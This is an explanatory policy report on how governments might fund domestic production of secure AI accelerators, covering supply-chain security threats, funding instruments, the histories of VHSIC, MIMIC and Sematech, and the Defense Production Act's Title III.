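# Government funding for domestic production of secure AI hardware

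## What secure AI hardware is and how governments can pay for it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. A secure AI accelerator is one whose manufacture somebody can vouch for and whose design resists tampering, theft of data or models, and hidden alteration. Governments want such chips for defence and other sensitive work. The US defence department is putting AI into munitions and drones, yet foreign-owned factories abroad make most of the advanced chips this requires, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The American share of world chip manufacturing, by sales, fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. In 2022 it was zero at process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) below 10 nanometres,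 where smaller numbers mean newer generations. Commercial companies have little reason to make secure accelerators unprompted, so a government that wants them has to pay.

### From design to server

Work on an accelerator begins at a design company. Nvidia has about 70 percent of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are spending billions on their own chips. Engineers design the circuit in software and combine it with ready-made blocks bought from other companies. An attacker at this stage can add a hardware Trojan, a small hidden circuit that stays inactive until a rare input triggers it, then leaks data or disrupts the chip.

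*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the danger of Trojans from 0 to 10, with 10 for a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer who all conspire. The rating drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers know the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that tests will almost never activate, whereas a factory has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where inspectors can find it more easily. The scale ranks the threats but does not measure how far apart they are. Still, on this ranking, the designer is a more dangerous insider than the manufacturer, and moving the factory home does not remove that threat.

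The designer sends a layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. At this stage, one person with access to the files can do damage. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied standard cells, the small stock logic blocks that designers combine into a chip, and found pairs that do opposite things yet look the same under an electron microscope. By swapping such cells, they designed a back door into a simple processor core that microscope inspection would miss. Nobody can patch such a change after manufacture, and the inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. The chips in the study came from nodes between 90 and 28 nanometres, far behind the 3-nanometre technology now entering accelerators. The smallest node did worst,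 which is a bad sign for newer ones, though the study did not cover them or test whether electrical measurements would expose the swap. The paper also suggests that designers leave out the look-alike cells, which would be an inexpensive defence.

Foundries also have trade secrets that can be stolen. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC employee who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison for collecting TSMC's trade secrets through old colleagues, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC* (2026). The court said Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win TSMC's business. In July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees over a trade secret leak, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).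 An outside manufacturer can also make extra copies of a design or let counterfeits into the supply, two of the risks that *CIPHR* (2026) attributes to outsourcing. Dealers also recycle discarded chips into new hardware, which then performs worse.

To become an accelerator, a logic chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely in one unit. TSMC also does this packaging, setting the chips side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. The main danger with memory and packaging is an interruption in supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output, followed by a memory shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Governments can also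 interrupt supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls nearly closed that market. A country that builds a logic factory but neglects memory and packaging will still depend on others for those parts of the chain.

Before the chip ships, technicians test it and load its secret keys. If the keys leak at that point, every security feature that relies on them fails. The accelerator then goes into a server with parts from other suppliers, such as host processors, network cards and storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* excludes these parts from an accelerator's cost, and a programme that pays only for the accelerator leaves them unsecured.

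In the server, attackers mainly want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone with physical access to a graphics processor could extract an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between that processor and the rest of the computer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes this attack and several others. Attackers can also infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) names accelerators as attractive targets for this. Hardware attacks are only some of the 38 distinct ways to attack model weights that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues counted in a 2024 report for the American research institute RAND. A summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive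 co-wrote the report, also describes five security levels for defenders.

### Three separate aims

These threats need different remedies, but the phrase "secure chips" often obscures the differences. One aim is to make chips domestically, which protects supply against blockades, export bans and foreign shortages but does not protect against a dishonest engineer in the domestic factory.

A second aim is for chips to be trusted, meaning that someone has checked the people and processes involved in making them. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes trust in these terms, and the US defence department certifies it through Trusted Supplier accreditation.

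Security by design is a property of the chip itself. It includes tamper resistance and remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement that lets a distant party check its hardware and the software it is running. Google already checks the chips in its data centres in a similar way, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American defence think tank CNAS. Attestation is one building block for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of AI hardware that enforce rules or prove facts about how it is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four: proof of what a training run involved, proof of how many accelerators work together, proof of location, and licences that a chip needs in order to run.

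A chip can have any one of these properties without the other two. An Nvidia accelerator made by TSMC in Taiwan has security features, but for an American buyer it is not domestic and has no government certificate. An ordinary commercial chip made in Arizona is domestic but may have neither of the other properties. A government could get guarded chips from abroad by vetting the staff of a factory in an allied country, but the vetting would not add tamper protection to the circuit.

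The aims can also conflict. Only a factory with large commercial sales can afford the newest process node, so a foundry that depends on defence orders falls behind. The National Academies committee concluded in 2024 that, as long as foreign companies lead, the defence department can have a "trusted" chip or a most advanced one, but not one that is both.

Specialists disagree about how far commercial accelerators are from being secure by design. CNAS found that leading chips already have many of the needed features but are not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms could close the gap in 18 months to four years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that when the same chip runs AI workloads and secures them, tighter security may mean delaying the whole product or changing its supply chain,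 which runs against commercial incentives. It also argues that without major effort, the security features will probably have flaws that cannot be repaired. Separate security hardware would avoid the conflict with commercial incentives. The disagreement matters for public funding because hardening a chip that already sells in volume costs far less than developing a new one.

None of this covers software. An accelerator runs whatever program its machine-learning toolchain produces from data and model code. The toolchain consists of the training framework, compiler, libraries and runtime. Assurance about the program requires tool qualification, meaning evidence that satisfies a certifying authority that a software tool is reliable enough for a stated use.

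### Why the market supplies few of them

Defence departments were once the chip industry's most important customers but are now minor ones. GAO found in 2015 that the US department had very little influence on the market because its needs were low in volume, unusual and sometimes for technology with no commercial demand. In 2024 the National Academies committee reported that leading chip companies do not seek the department's business, and sometimes avoid it, because of slow procurement, security rules, export restrictions and small orders.

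Small orders make each chip more expensive because the cost of designing a chip and preparing its production, called non-recurring cost, is the same however many chips a company makes. For an advanced AI chip, this cost is roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*, from August 2026. The news site TechRound, citing Reuters, adds that software and supporting systems can double that amount.

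A chip's break-even price is N/Q + m, where N is the non-recurring cost, Q is the number of chips made and m is the cost of making one more. A $500 million design adds $500 to the break-even price of each chip if 1,000,000 are made, and $50,000 if 10,000 are made. The small customer therefore has to cover a hundred times the design cost per chip, even if the silicon is identical.

Companies can reduce one part of the cost of a new chip by putting several designs on one set of masks, the expensive stencils that print a circuit onto silicon. They cannot split the cost of design work this way, and an accelerator big enough to fill a mask leaves no room for other designs.

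The National Academies committee estimated that production costs 20 to 30 percent more in the United States than elsewhere, largely because rival governments subsidise their factories. Guarded production requires extra time and paperwork from a supplier, which its commercial customers do not reward. Security by design is also hard for buyers to see. Even an electron microscope can miss a back door, so an ordinary customer comparing two accelerators will look at speed and price, and a company that spends more on security may get nothing in return.

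### The instruments

Governments can use push funding, which pays for effort or capacity before a product exists, or pull funding, which pays only for a result. Most instruments are clearly one or the other. If a project fails, the government has already spent money under push funding but pays nothing under pull funding.

| Instrument | How it works | Type | Who loses if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
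| Grant | The government gives money towards a factory or project and does not ask for it back. | Push | The government loses the grant, and the company loses whatever it added. |
| Loan or loan guarantee | The government lends, or promises a private lender that it will repay if the company cannot. | Push | The company, until it defaults; then the government. |
| Research contract | The government pays a company or university for stated work towards a chip or method. | Push | The government, which pays for the work whether or not a product follows. |
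| Tax credit | A company subtracts part of what it invested from its tax bill. | Push | Mostly the company; the government loses the credited share. |
| Equity stake | The government buys shares in a company. | Push | The government, along with the other shareholders. It also shares any gains. |
| Purchase commitment | The government promises to buy a set quantity from a supplier. | Pull | The company, until it delivers. The government may end up with chips it no longer needs. |
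| Advance market commitment | The government makes a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets stated standards. | Pull | The company. If nobody meets the standards, the government pays nothing. |
| Accreditation | An authority certifies that a company's people, sites, processes or tools meet a standard. No money moves. | Neither, though it acts as pull where only certified companies may sell. | The company, which pays to comply and may get no orders. |

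Pull funding can cost the government as much on average as a research contract, even though it pays only for success. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the $500 million design has an even chance of working and that the government wants 10,000 chips. Under a research contract, the government pays the $500 million and bears the loss if the design fails. Under an advance market commitment, it pays nothing on failure, but a company facing even odds will not start unless success brings in $1 billion above production costs, or $100,000 a chip. On average the government spends $500 million either way. The commitment gives companies with poor odds a reason to stay away, and a company would know its odds better than any official. But a small company may be unable to raise $500 million on the strength of a promise.

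Some proposals combine types of funding or offer something other than money. CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies access to export markets if they build in a set of security features, which would cost the treasury nothing. The National Academies committee proposed that the defence department pay a percentage of the cost of a new process node and of an American foundry to run it. In return, the department would have priority in an emergency to buy up to the same percentage of the factory's output at commercial prices. The company could sell that capacity to anyone the rest of the time. The committee also considered copying the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines pledge aircraft for emergencies in exchange for peacetime military business. It doubted that chipmakers would accept a similar deal, because the department buys too few chips to make it worthwhile.

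## American chip research programmes of the 1980s and 1990s

In the 1960s the US defence department bought over 70 percent of the integrated circuits sold in America. By 1978 commercial customers bought more than 90 percent, and many new weapons carried chips at least ten years behind those sold commercially. The department responded with three large research programmes, all of them push funding. Through VHSIC it paid companies, mostly weapons contractors, to design faster chips. Through MIMIC it paid teams of companies to make microwave chips cheaply. It also paid half the costs of Sematech, an industry consortium.

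### VHSIC

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme ran from March 1980 to September 1990 and cost about $918 million, according to its final report, the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). It aimed to give weapon designers military-grade chips as advanced as the best commercial ones. Planners set first-generation targets of 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) for feature size, the width of the smallest detail on a chip, and 25 megahertz for clock speed. The second-generation targets were 0.5 microns and 100 megahertz. Planners also wanted processing power, measured as logic gates per square centimetre multiplied by clock speed, to rise twentyfold between the two generations. Since clock speed would rise fourfold, gate density had to rise fivefold.

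Nine companies spent 1980 drawing up plans, which the programme called Phase 0. In May 1981 six of them (Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse) won Phase 1 contracts worth $167 million to build the 1.25-micron chips. Honeywell, IBM and TRW began Phase 2, at 0.5 microns, in November 1984. Phase 3 ran alongside Phases 1 and 2 and consisted of smaller contracts for materials, manufacturing tools, packaging and radiation resistance.

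The contractors demonstrated 29 types of chip at 1.25 microns and nine at 0.5 microns, and the programme office reported that at both sizes the prototypes came before equivalent commercial chips. The most ambitious was a "superchip" that TRW designed and Motorola made, with over 4 million transistors, more than half of them spares that could take over from faulty ones. It worked when TRW showed it in December 1989, but according to the programme's chronology it ran at 12 megahertz, far below the Phase 2 target of 100.

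Getting the chips into weapons took much longer. The first VHSIC chip worked in February 1983, and the first system containing such chips, an electronic warfare pod, flew in July 1986. The final report's two best examples of early use were a computer for naval aircraft, due for production in 1990, and a radar processor for the F-16 fighter, due in 1991, by which time the programme was over. Systems that did use the chips benefited. In the naval computer, five VHSIC chips replaced 13 older ones, the cost of chips during development fell from $2.55 million to $650,000, and the time from design to working prototype fell from 42 months to 30.

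Larry Sumney, the programme's first director, blamed the delay on the ten years that the department typically needs to develop a weapon. GAO (1985) put more weight on the contractors. It found significant delays in developing and verifying the first-generation chips and advised the department to drop another $62.2 million of planned subsidies for putting them into weapons. It thought that finishing the chips and having outsiders test them would do more to get them used early. The department disagreed, and Congress raised the programme's funding.

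Manufacturing was a further obstacle. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and weapon designers cannot plan around a chip that usually comes out defective. The programme office had to add a yield effort to the Phase 1 contracts in 1984, but yields on the pilot lines afterwards still ranged from under 10 percent, which the office called marginal, to over 70 percent. The military also tested and approved each chip type separately, often on a low-volume line. Officials developed a procedure for approving a whole production line at once only towards the end of the programme.

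The choice of contractors may have mattered too. Most of the main contractors were defence electronics companies, and commercial chipmakers such as Motorola and National Semiconductor took part as subcontractors. William Perry, a former head of research at the department, said in 1987 that the programme had only partly succeeded in joining the two groups. Congress had meanwhile asked for arms-export controls on VHSIC technology, although such controls had previously covered only chips designed specifically for military use. The office released the technology piece by piece from 1984.

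The programme's most durable product was VHDL, the VHSIC Hardware Description Language, which engineers use to describe what a chip does and how its parts connect, then simulate the design before anyone makes it. A second manufacturer, or an engineer replacing the part decades later, can work from the same description. The engineering body IEEE adopted VHDL as a standard, and the defence department required it for custom digital chips designed after September 1988. For a customer with small orders, cheaper design is worth more than a faster circuit. Sumney put the cost of chip design at $100 to $200 per gate in 1980 and under $1 for some designs by the end of the decade, and credited VHSIC with a significant part of the fall, though by no means all.

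How much VHSIC sped up chip development is a matter of judgement. Leonard Weisberg, who started the programme at the Defense Department and later became a Honeywell vice president, estimated that it brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years. He also estimated that contractors invested at least twice what the government paid them, including about $300 million from Honeywell. Weisberg was not a neutral judge, and companies would have spent some of that money anyway because they had commercial reasons to develop smaller features. The programme's planners had also chosen goals within reach of what leading companies were already developing. Blessing (2025) was less favourable, concluding in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* that VHSIC produced no major advances and that its main success was to turn American chipmakers towards long-term research and specialisation.

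### MIMIC

The Microwave and Millimeter Wave Monolithic Integrated Circuits programme (MIMIC) began in 1987 under DARPA, the defence department's research agency, with a budget of $600 million, according to Microwave Journal's *The Road from RFIC to SoC*. Its chips send, receive and amplify radio signals at very high frequencies. They were made of gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster than in silicon. "Monolithic" means that the whole circuit sits on one chip, whereas earlier microwave circuits used separate transistors mounted on a board.

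*Evolution of the Department of Defense Millimeter and Microwave Monolithic Integrated Circuit* (Pittman, 2007), an army history of the programme, traces it to work on seekers, the small radars in a missile's nose that find the target. Each seeker is destroyed when it is used, so its price matters a great deal to anyone who wants cheap missiles. In the early 1980s the army's missile command surveyed industry and found 40 companies working on millimetre and microwave integrated circuits, with few projects on how to manufacture them. The science existed, but military orders for gallium arsenide were too small to reward a company for developing a production process or improving its yield.

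The stated objective of DARPA's MIMIC programme was to produce "affordable, available, and broadly applicable" front ends for weapon systems (DARPA, *MIMIC*). Eliot Cohen, who directed it, described the task as turning years of gallium arsenide research into a process that factories could run efficiently (Cohen 1989, in *MIMIC*). A more efficient process can lower the price of each chip by raising the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a finished wafer costs $5,000 and holds 500 chips. At a yield of 20 percent, 100 chips work and each costs $50. At 80 percent, 400 work and each costs $12.50, with no change in the design.

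The programme tried to raise yield in several ways. Teams led by Hughes, by TRW, by Raytheon with Texas Instruments, and by ITT with Martin Marietta had to demonstrate hardware. DARPA based their goals on what a radar, communications set or missile needed, so that materials research, circuit design and testing all worked towards the same requirement. Pittman counts the early work on measurement and standards among the main reasons for success, since a factory cannot correct a fault that it cannot measure reliably. Microwave Journal's history stresses the "production discipline" that came with making the chips in volume.

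Phased-array radar was an early use of the chips. It steers its beam electronically, using many small antenna elements that each have their own transmitting and receiving circuits. A radar with a thousand elements needs at least a thousand sets of chips, so each dollar saved per set saves at least a thousand dollars per radar. As yields rose and costs fell, mobile phone designers adopted the technology for the amplifier that lets a battery-powered phone reach a distant mast. The market for the chips shifted from mainly military when officials planned MIMIC to mainly commercial by the time it ended.

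Defense Media Network attributes America's dominant share of a multibillion-dollar supply business to DARPA's investment in MIMIC, and Stevenson, in *DARPA rattles up a half century*, ties the programme to billions of dollars of sales at RF Micro Devices and Skyworks, two makers of phone chips. Both accounts are plausible, but they come from admirers and do not compare MIMIC with what would have happened without it. Phone makers needed gallium arsenide amplifiers in larger quantities than any army would order, and that demand would have pushed yields up no matter who had paid for the early factories. Title III of the Defense Production Act, which finances domestic production capacity, separately supported the companies that made gallium arsenide wafers. MIMIC can reasonably be credited with the working production lines that American companies had when the phone market arrived.

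MIMIC overlapped with VHSIC and had the same customer, the Department of Defense, but it made low cost a goal from the start. VHSIC had set targets for speed and feature size, and added a yield target later as a correction. MIMIC also benefited from luck, because missiles and mobile phones turned out to need the same kind of chip.

### Sematech

The third programme, Sematech, was a response to competition from Japan, whose companies were taking the world chip market from American ones by the mid-1980s. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the defence department, called this a threat to national security. That August, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up Sematech as a joint laboratory for manufacturing technology. Its benchmarks showed that American factories had fallen well behind Japanese ones. In American factories 80 to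 90 percent of wafers reached the end of the production line, against 98 percent in Japan, according to a panel in the National Academies' *The U.S. Experience*, and direct labour in Japanese plants was roughly twice as productive.

Sematech's budget was about $200 million a year. Congress let the defence department, through DARPA, match members' contributions up to $100 million a year, at first for five years. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The fee was a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones, and Cypress Semiconductor was among those that said they could not afford it. More than half of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for six to thirty months. Sematech could not sell chips. It turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988.

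At first the consortium tried to develop manufacturing processes on its own production line, planning to shrink circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. It bought machines, tested them and passed the results to members. Within a few years it was spending most of its money on outside equipment makers. Payments to them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million, while purchases of equipment for its own line fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. These figures come from *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

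The change made sense for competing companies. Chipmakers have little reason to share the best parts of their secret manufacturing processes, but they all buy machines and would all suffer if the American suppliers disappeared. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) identified those suppliers as the programme's main beneficiaries. It also faulted the consortium for starting with a mission too big for its budget and for paying too little attention at first to the suppliers' shrinking market share. In its largest effort, the consortium spent $145 million between 1988 and 1992 on two makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers.

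LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that it had given up on advanced processes in favour of cash grants to equipment companies. Outsiders complained that a half-public laboratory was giving some American companies an advantage over others, because under the original rules a supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Sematech dropped the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

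GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (July 1992) concluded that the consortium would probably meet its goal of making state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment by the end of 1992. Meeting the goal would bring the American industry level with Japan's. The decline of American chipmakers and equipment suppliers seemed to have stopped.

### Did the Sematech subsidy work?

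American chipmakers recovered their position in the years after 1987, and Sematech often gets some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow pointed to other changes in the same period. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan limited foreign competition. Demand was also shifting from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Because these changes may explain most of the recovery, Irwin and Klenow studied the narrower question of how Sematech membership affected a company's own research spending.

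Irwin and Klenow considered two ways SEMATECH could affect its members' research spending. Companies tend to spend too little on research whose results leak to rivals, and a subsidised consortium might commit them to spending more. Members' total research spending would then rise, by at most the 1 percent of sales that they paid in fees. Alternatively, the fourteen members might have been running the same experiments separately, in which case sharing the results would let each of them spend less. Irwin and Klenow argued that only the first effect justifies public money, since companies already have an incentive to fund cooperation that saves them money.

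One study used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, six of them Sematech members, to compare research spending as a share of sales. It controlled for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and swings that affected the whole industry. It estimated that membership lowered this share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending in the sample. This result fits the theory that members spent less because they shared research much better than the theory that Sematech committed them to spending more.

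The paper's model also gives a rough estimate of what the sharing was worth. It treats one dollar spent at Sematech as replacing θ dollars of each member's own research. If 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government doubles it, each can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales, and saves 28θ − 1 percent after paying its fee. A saving of 1.4 percent means θ is about 0.086. A dollar spent at Sematech would then replace almost nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all fourteen. Without the federal half, each member would save 14θ − 1 percent, or 0.2 percent of sales. On these assumptions, most of the members' gain came from the subsidy.

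The estimate is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The original paper had swapped two sets of columns, so the figures labelled as research relative to sales were really research relative to assets. With the labels corrected, the published estimates of the effect on research relative to sales ranged from 1.0 to 1.5 points. The estimate that counted large and small companies equally was actually close to zero, while the one that gave more weight to large companies held up at 1.5 points. Only 11 of the 71 companies in the sample were broad-based chipmakers like the Sematech members, and 12 did not make or design chips at all.

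Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data. Members still seemed to spend somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were very large and the estimates varied with the choice of companies and years. They also rejected the inference about the subsidy. Shared research can make a company's own projects more profitable, and so lead it to start projects it would otherwise have skipped. A fall in spending means only that the savings from sharing outweighed any such effect. Even if nothing leaks to rivals, society can also gain more from an invention than its owner does, so a subsidy may still be worth paying.

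Lower research spending by Sematech's members seems to show neither that the subsidy failed nor that it worked. Irwin and Klenow also found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to other companies, more than saved research could explain, but found no clear effect on productivity or investment. The sample had too few members, and too many other things changed at the same time, to isolate Sematech's effect. They were more open to the case for public support in *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), where they noted that a significant fraction of chip-making knowledge spills over between companies, which may justify government help.

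Other researchers measured benefits instead of spending and viewed the consortium more favourably. Link et al. (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated members' returns on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. But these were private returns, not gains to the public, and companies might have paid for projects with good private returns unaided. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, for about $17 million a year in contributions. That is the company's own estimate, though Intel could leave the consortium and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

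John Horrigan, in a 1996 doctoral thesis that Flamm and Wang summarise, tracked share prices after Sematech's technical announcements. Prices rose for members that made both chips and the computers or other systems that used them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and hardly moved for pure chipmakers such as Intel. There was also some evidence that companies outside the consortium gained. Such spillovers would justify a subsidy, but share prices reflect what investors expected, not necessarily what happened.

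The largest claim made for Sematech is that it sped up the whole industry. In 1992 its new chief executive, William Spencer, set out to cut the time between process nodes from three years to two. The consortium led the writing of a roadmap in which chipmakers and suppliers agreed what each new node would need, when, and which problems threatened the schedule. The 250-nanometre node arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had forecast, and a two-year interval then became standard. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, found that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. He thinks coordination and fiercer global competition both helped. Flamm was assessing a policy he had helped to make, as he had been one of the officials behind the consortium's later opening to foreign members.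 It is hard to say how much the roadmap contributed to the faster pace, and harder still to say how much the subsidy did, since the roadmap cost little and continued without the subsidy.

Federal funding for Sematech stopped after the 1996 fiscal year. Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* reported that the total had reached $690 million, which members had matched. The members themselves announced the end of federal funding in 1994, although the defence department had been planning to withdraw since at least 1992. They then continued to fund the consortium at higher levels than before and admitted foreign companies. Congress tried the consortium model again in 2022 with the National Semiconductor Technology Center, but in 2025 the Commerce Department voided its agreement with the non-profit that ran the centre.

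The only result Flamm and Wang regard as certain is that a substantial part of the membership found Sematech worth its price, since those members kept paying. The payments after 1996 do not show whether, without federal money, the fourteen companies would have set up the laboratory in 1987 or kept it going through the years when its aims were still changing, which is what a government deciding whether to subsidise a consortium needs to know.

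## Defense Production Act Title III

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the US government pay for production capacity, whereas VHSIC, MIMIC and Sematech paid for research and better ways of making chips. Congress passed the Act in 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea, so that American industry could supply the armed forces. The original Act had seven titles, but in 1953 Congress let four lapse, including those that granted powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

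Title I, which survived, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. That helps a buyer of secure accelerators only if a factory that can make them already exists under US jurisdiction. Title III could help build one. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but a single pandemic law in 2021 provided $10 billion of that. In ordinary years the programme gets a few hundred million dollars.

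### How the money moves

The process starts when officials identify a shortfall, meaning a material, component or technology that national defence needs and American industry cannot supply. Only a "domestic source" can receive the aid. The Act defines this as a business located in the United States or Canada or, in certain circumstances, Australia or Britain. A foreign-owned factory in Arizona could therefore qualify. The definition does not cover whether the factory's staff are trustworthy or its chips resist tampering, so officials who wanted either would have to require it in the contract.

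The forms of aid come with different conditions.

| Aid | Section of the Act | Main condition | Extra rule above $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | 301 | The agency giving the guarantee must consider the production necessary for national defence. | The president notifies Congress in writing. |
| Loan | 302 | The company cannot get the money from private lenders on reasonable terms. | The president notifies Congress in writing. |
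| Purchase, purchase commitment or subsidy | 303 | The president must sign a determination. | The government notifies Congress in writing, and Congress must pass an act. |

Section 303 is the most flexible part of Title III, but it also has the strictest test. It lets the government buy a factory's output, promise to buy it for up to ten years, or subsidise production. Before anyone signs a contract, the president must find in writing that the item is essential to national defence, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that aid under section 303 is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. Since 2014 the president has had to make these findings personally, though agency heads can handle the deals that follow.

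The government must also notify Congress of the shortfall in writing before it uses section 303. The notice goes to the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee the Act, rather than to the armed services committees.

The $50 million threshold applies to all outstanding aid for one shortfall. If two companies each receive $30 million to fix the same shortfall, their combined aid exceeds the threshold. Congress has sometimes set a higher ceiling for a particular item, as it did for beryllium and radiation-hardened chips.

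Under the U.S. Code, the president can waive section 303's main requirements, including the findings, the notice and the act of Congress, on either of two grounds. One is a national emergency declared by Congress or the president. The text does not require the emergency to be connected to the shortfall, and the United States has had at least one declared emergency in force continuously since 1979. The other is a finding by the president that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence.

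Presidents use the waiver often. In March 2020 Donald Trump waived the section 303 requirements for the duration of the pandemic emergency and let the health and homeland security secretaries use Title III, according to the U.S. Code (2022). Joe Biden used a waiver for defence supply chains in February 2023, and Trump used it again for a series of energy determinations in April 2026. The $50 million threshold therefore mostly restrains projects that are not a presidential priority.

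Title III money comes from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the defence secretary manages. The fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one fiscal year to the next, not counting money Congress appropriated during the year just ended. Anything above the cap goes back to the Treasury. In 2024 the defence department asked Congress to raise the cap to $1 billion.

### A $400 million packaging line

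Suppose a company wants to build a $400 million packaging line for secure accelerators in a guarded building in the United States, and asks the government to pay for it under section 303.

The president could easily find that the line is essential to national defence, but it would be harder to show that American industry will not provide the capability in time. Commercial companies are building packaging plants in the United States, some of them with CHIPS Act grants, and officials would have to explain why none of those plants would take small, guarded orders. Biden signed a determination in March 2023 that covered printed circuit boards and advanced packaging, so government lawyers might argue that the finding already exists. But if they treated the line as part of the shortfall covered by that determination, any aid still outstanding for that shortfall would count towards the same $50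 million.

At $400 million, the project is eight times the threshold. The company would have to raise $350 million elsewhere to avoid exceeding it, and splitting the project into eight contracts would not help because the limit applies to their total. The department could ask Congress to set a special ceiling, probably in the annual defence policy bill, and wait for it to pass. A waiver would be much quicker. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, under section 303, which shows that a deal of this size is possible when an administration wants it.

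Money is a bigger obstacle than the law. The department's Title III account received $321.9 million in ordinary appropriations for 2026, less than the cost of the packaging line. In its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the department, now called the Department of War, requests $477.3 million in ordinary appropriations for 2027. All of it would go to missiles, chemicals, batteries, metal castings, space and administration, with nothing for microelectronics. The department also requests $1.78 billion for microelectronics, but in a separate package that Congress has not passed. The House appropriations bill provides $552.8 million for the Act, and the packaging line would use 72 percent of it.

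The cap on the fund also gives officials a reason to commit money before they know whether the project is working. If the department signed a contract for the full $400 million, the money would no longer count as uncommitted and would fall outside the cap. A careful official might prefer to sign for $100 million and release the rest as the company shows that the production line works. But after the year of the appropriation, the remaining $300 million would take up 40 percent of the $750 million cap that all Title III projects share.

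If the line is built, it will need customers. The government could fund it with a loan, which would not require an act of Congress. Repaying $400 million over ten years at 5 percent interest costs about $52 million a year. That adds about $5,200 to each chip if the line packages 10,000 secure accelerators a year, or about $260 if it also packages 190,000 commercial chips a year. A grant would remove this charge but would not pay the engineers, replace the machines or keep the line up to date. A line that serves only the government would also need a purchase commitment, for which the department would have to set aside money.

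So the project would probably stall at the appropriation, and if it got past that, it could stall again when the subsidy ran out.

### What happened in other technologies

Published records contain more information about how much Title III could spend than about what it achieved. The fund's manager reports to Congress each year on the fund's activities, but the law does not require an analysis of whether past investments worked. A committee of government agencies also reports on the Act, but in 2014 Congress limited that committee's report to Title I.

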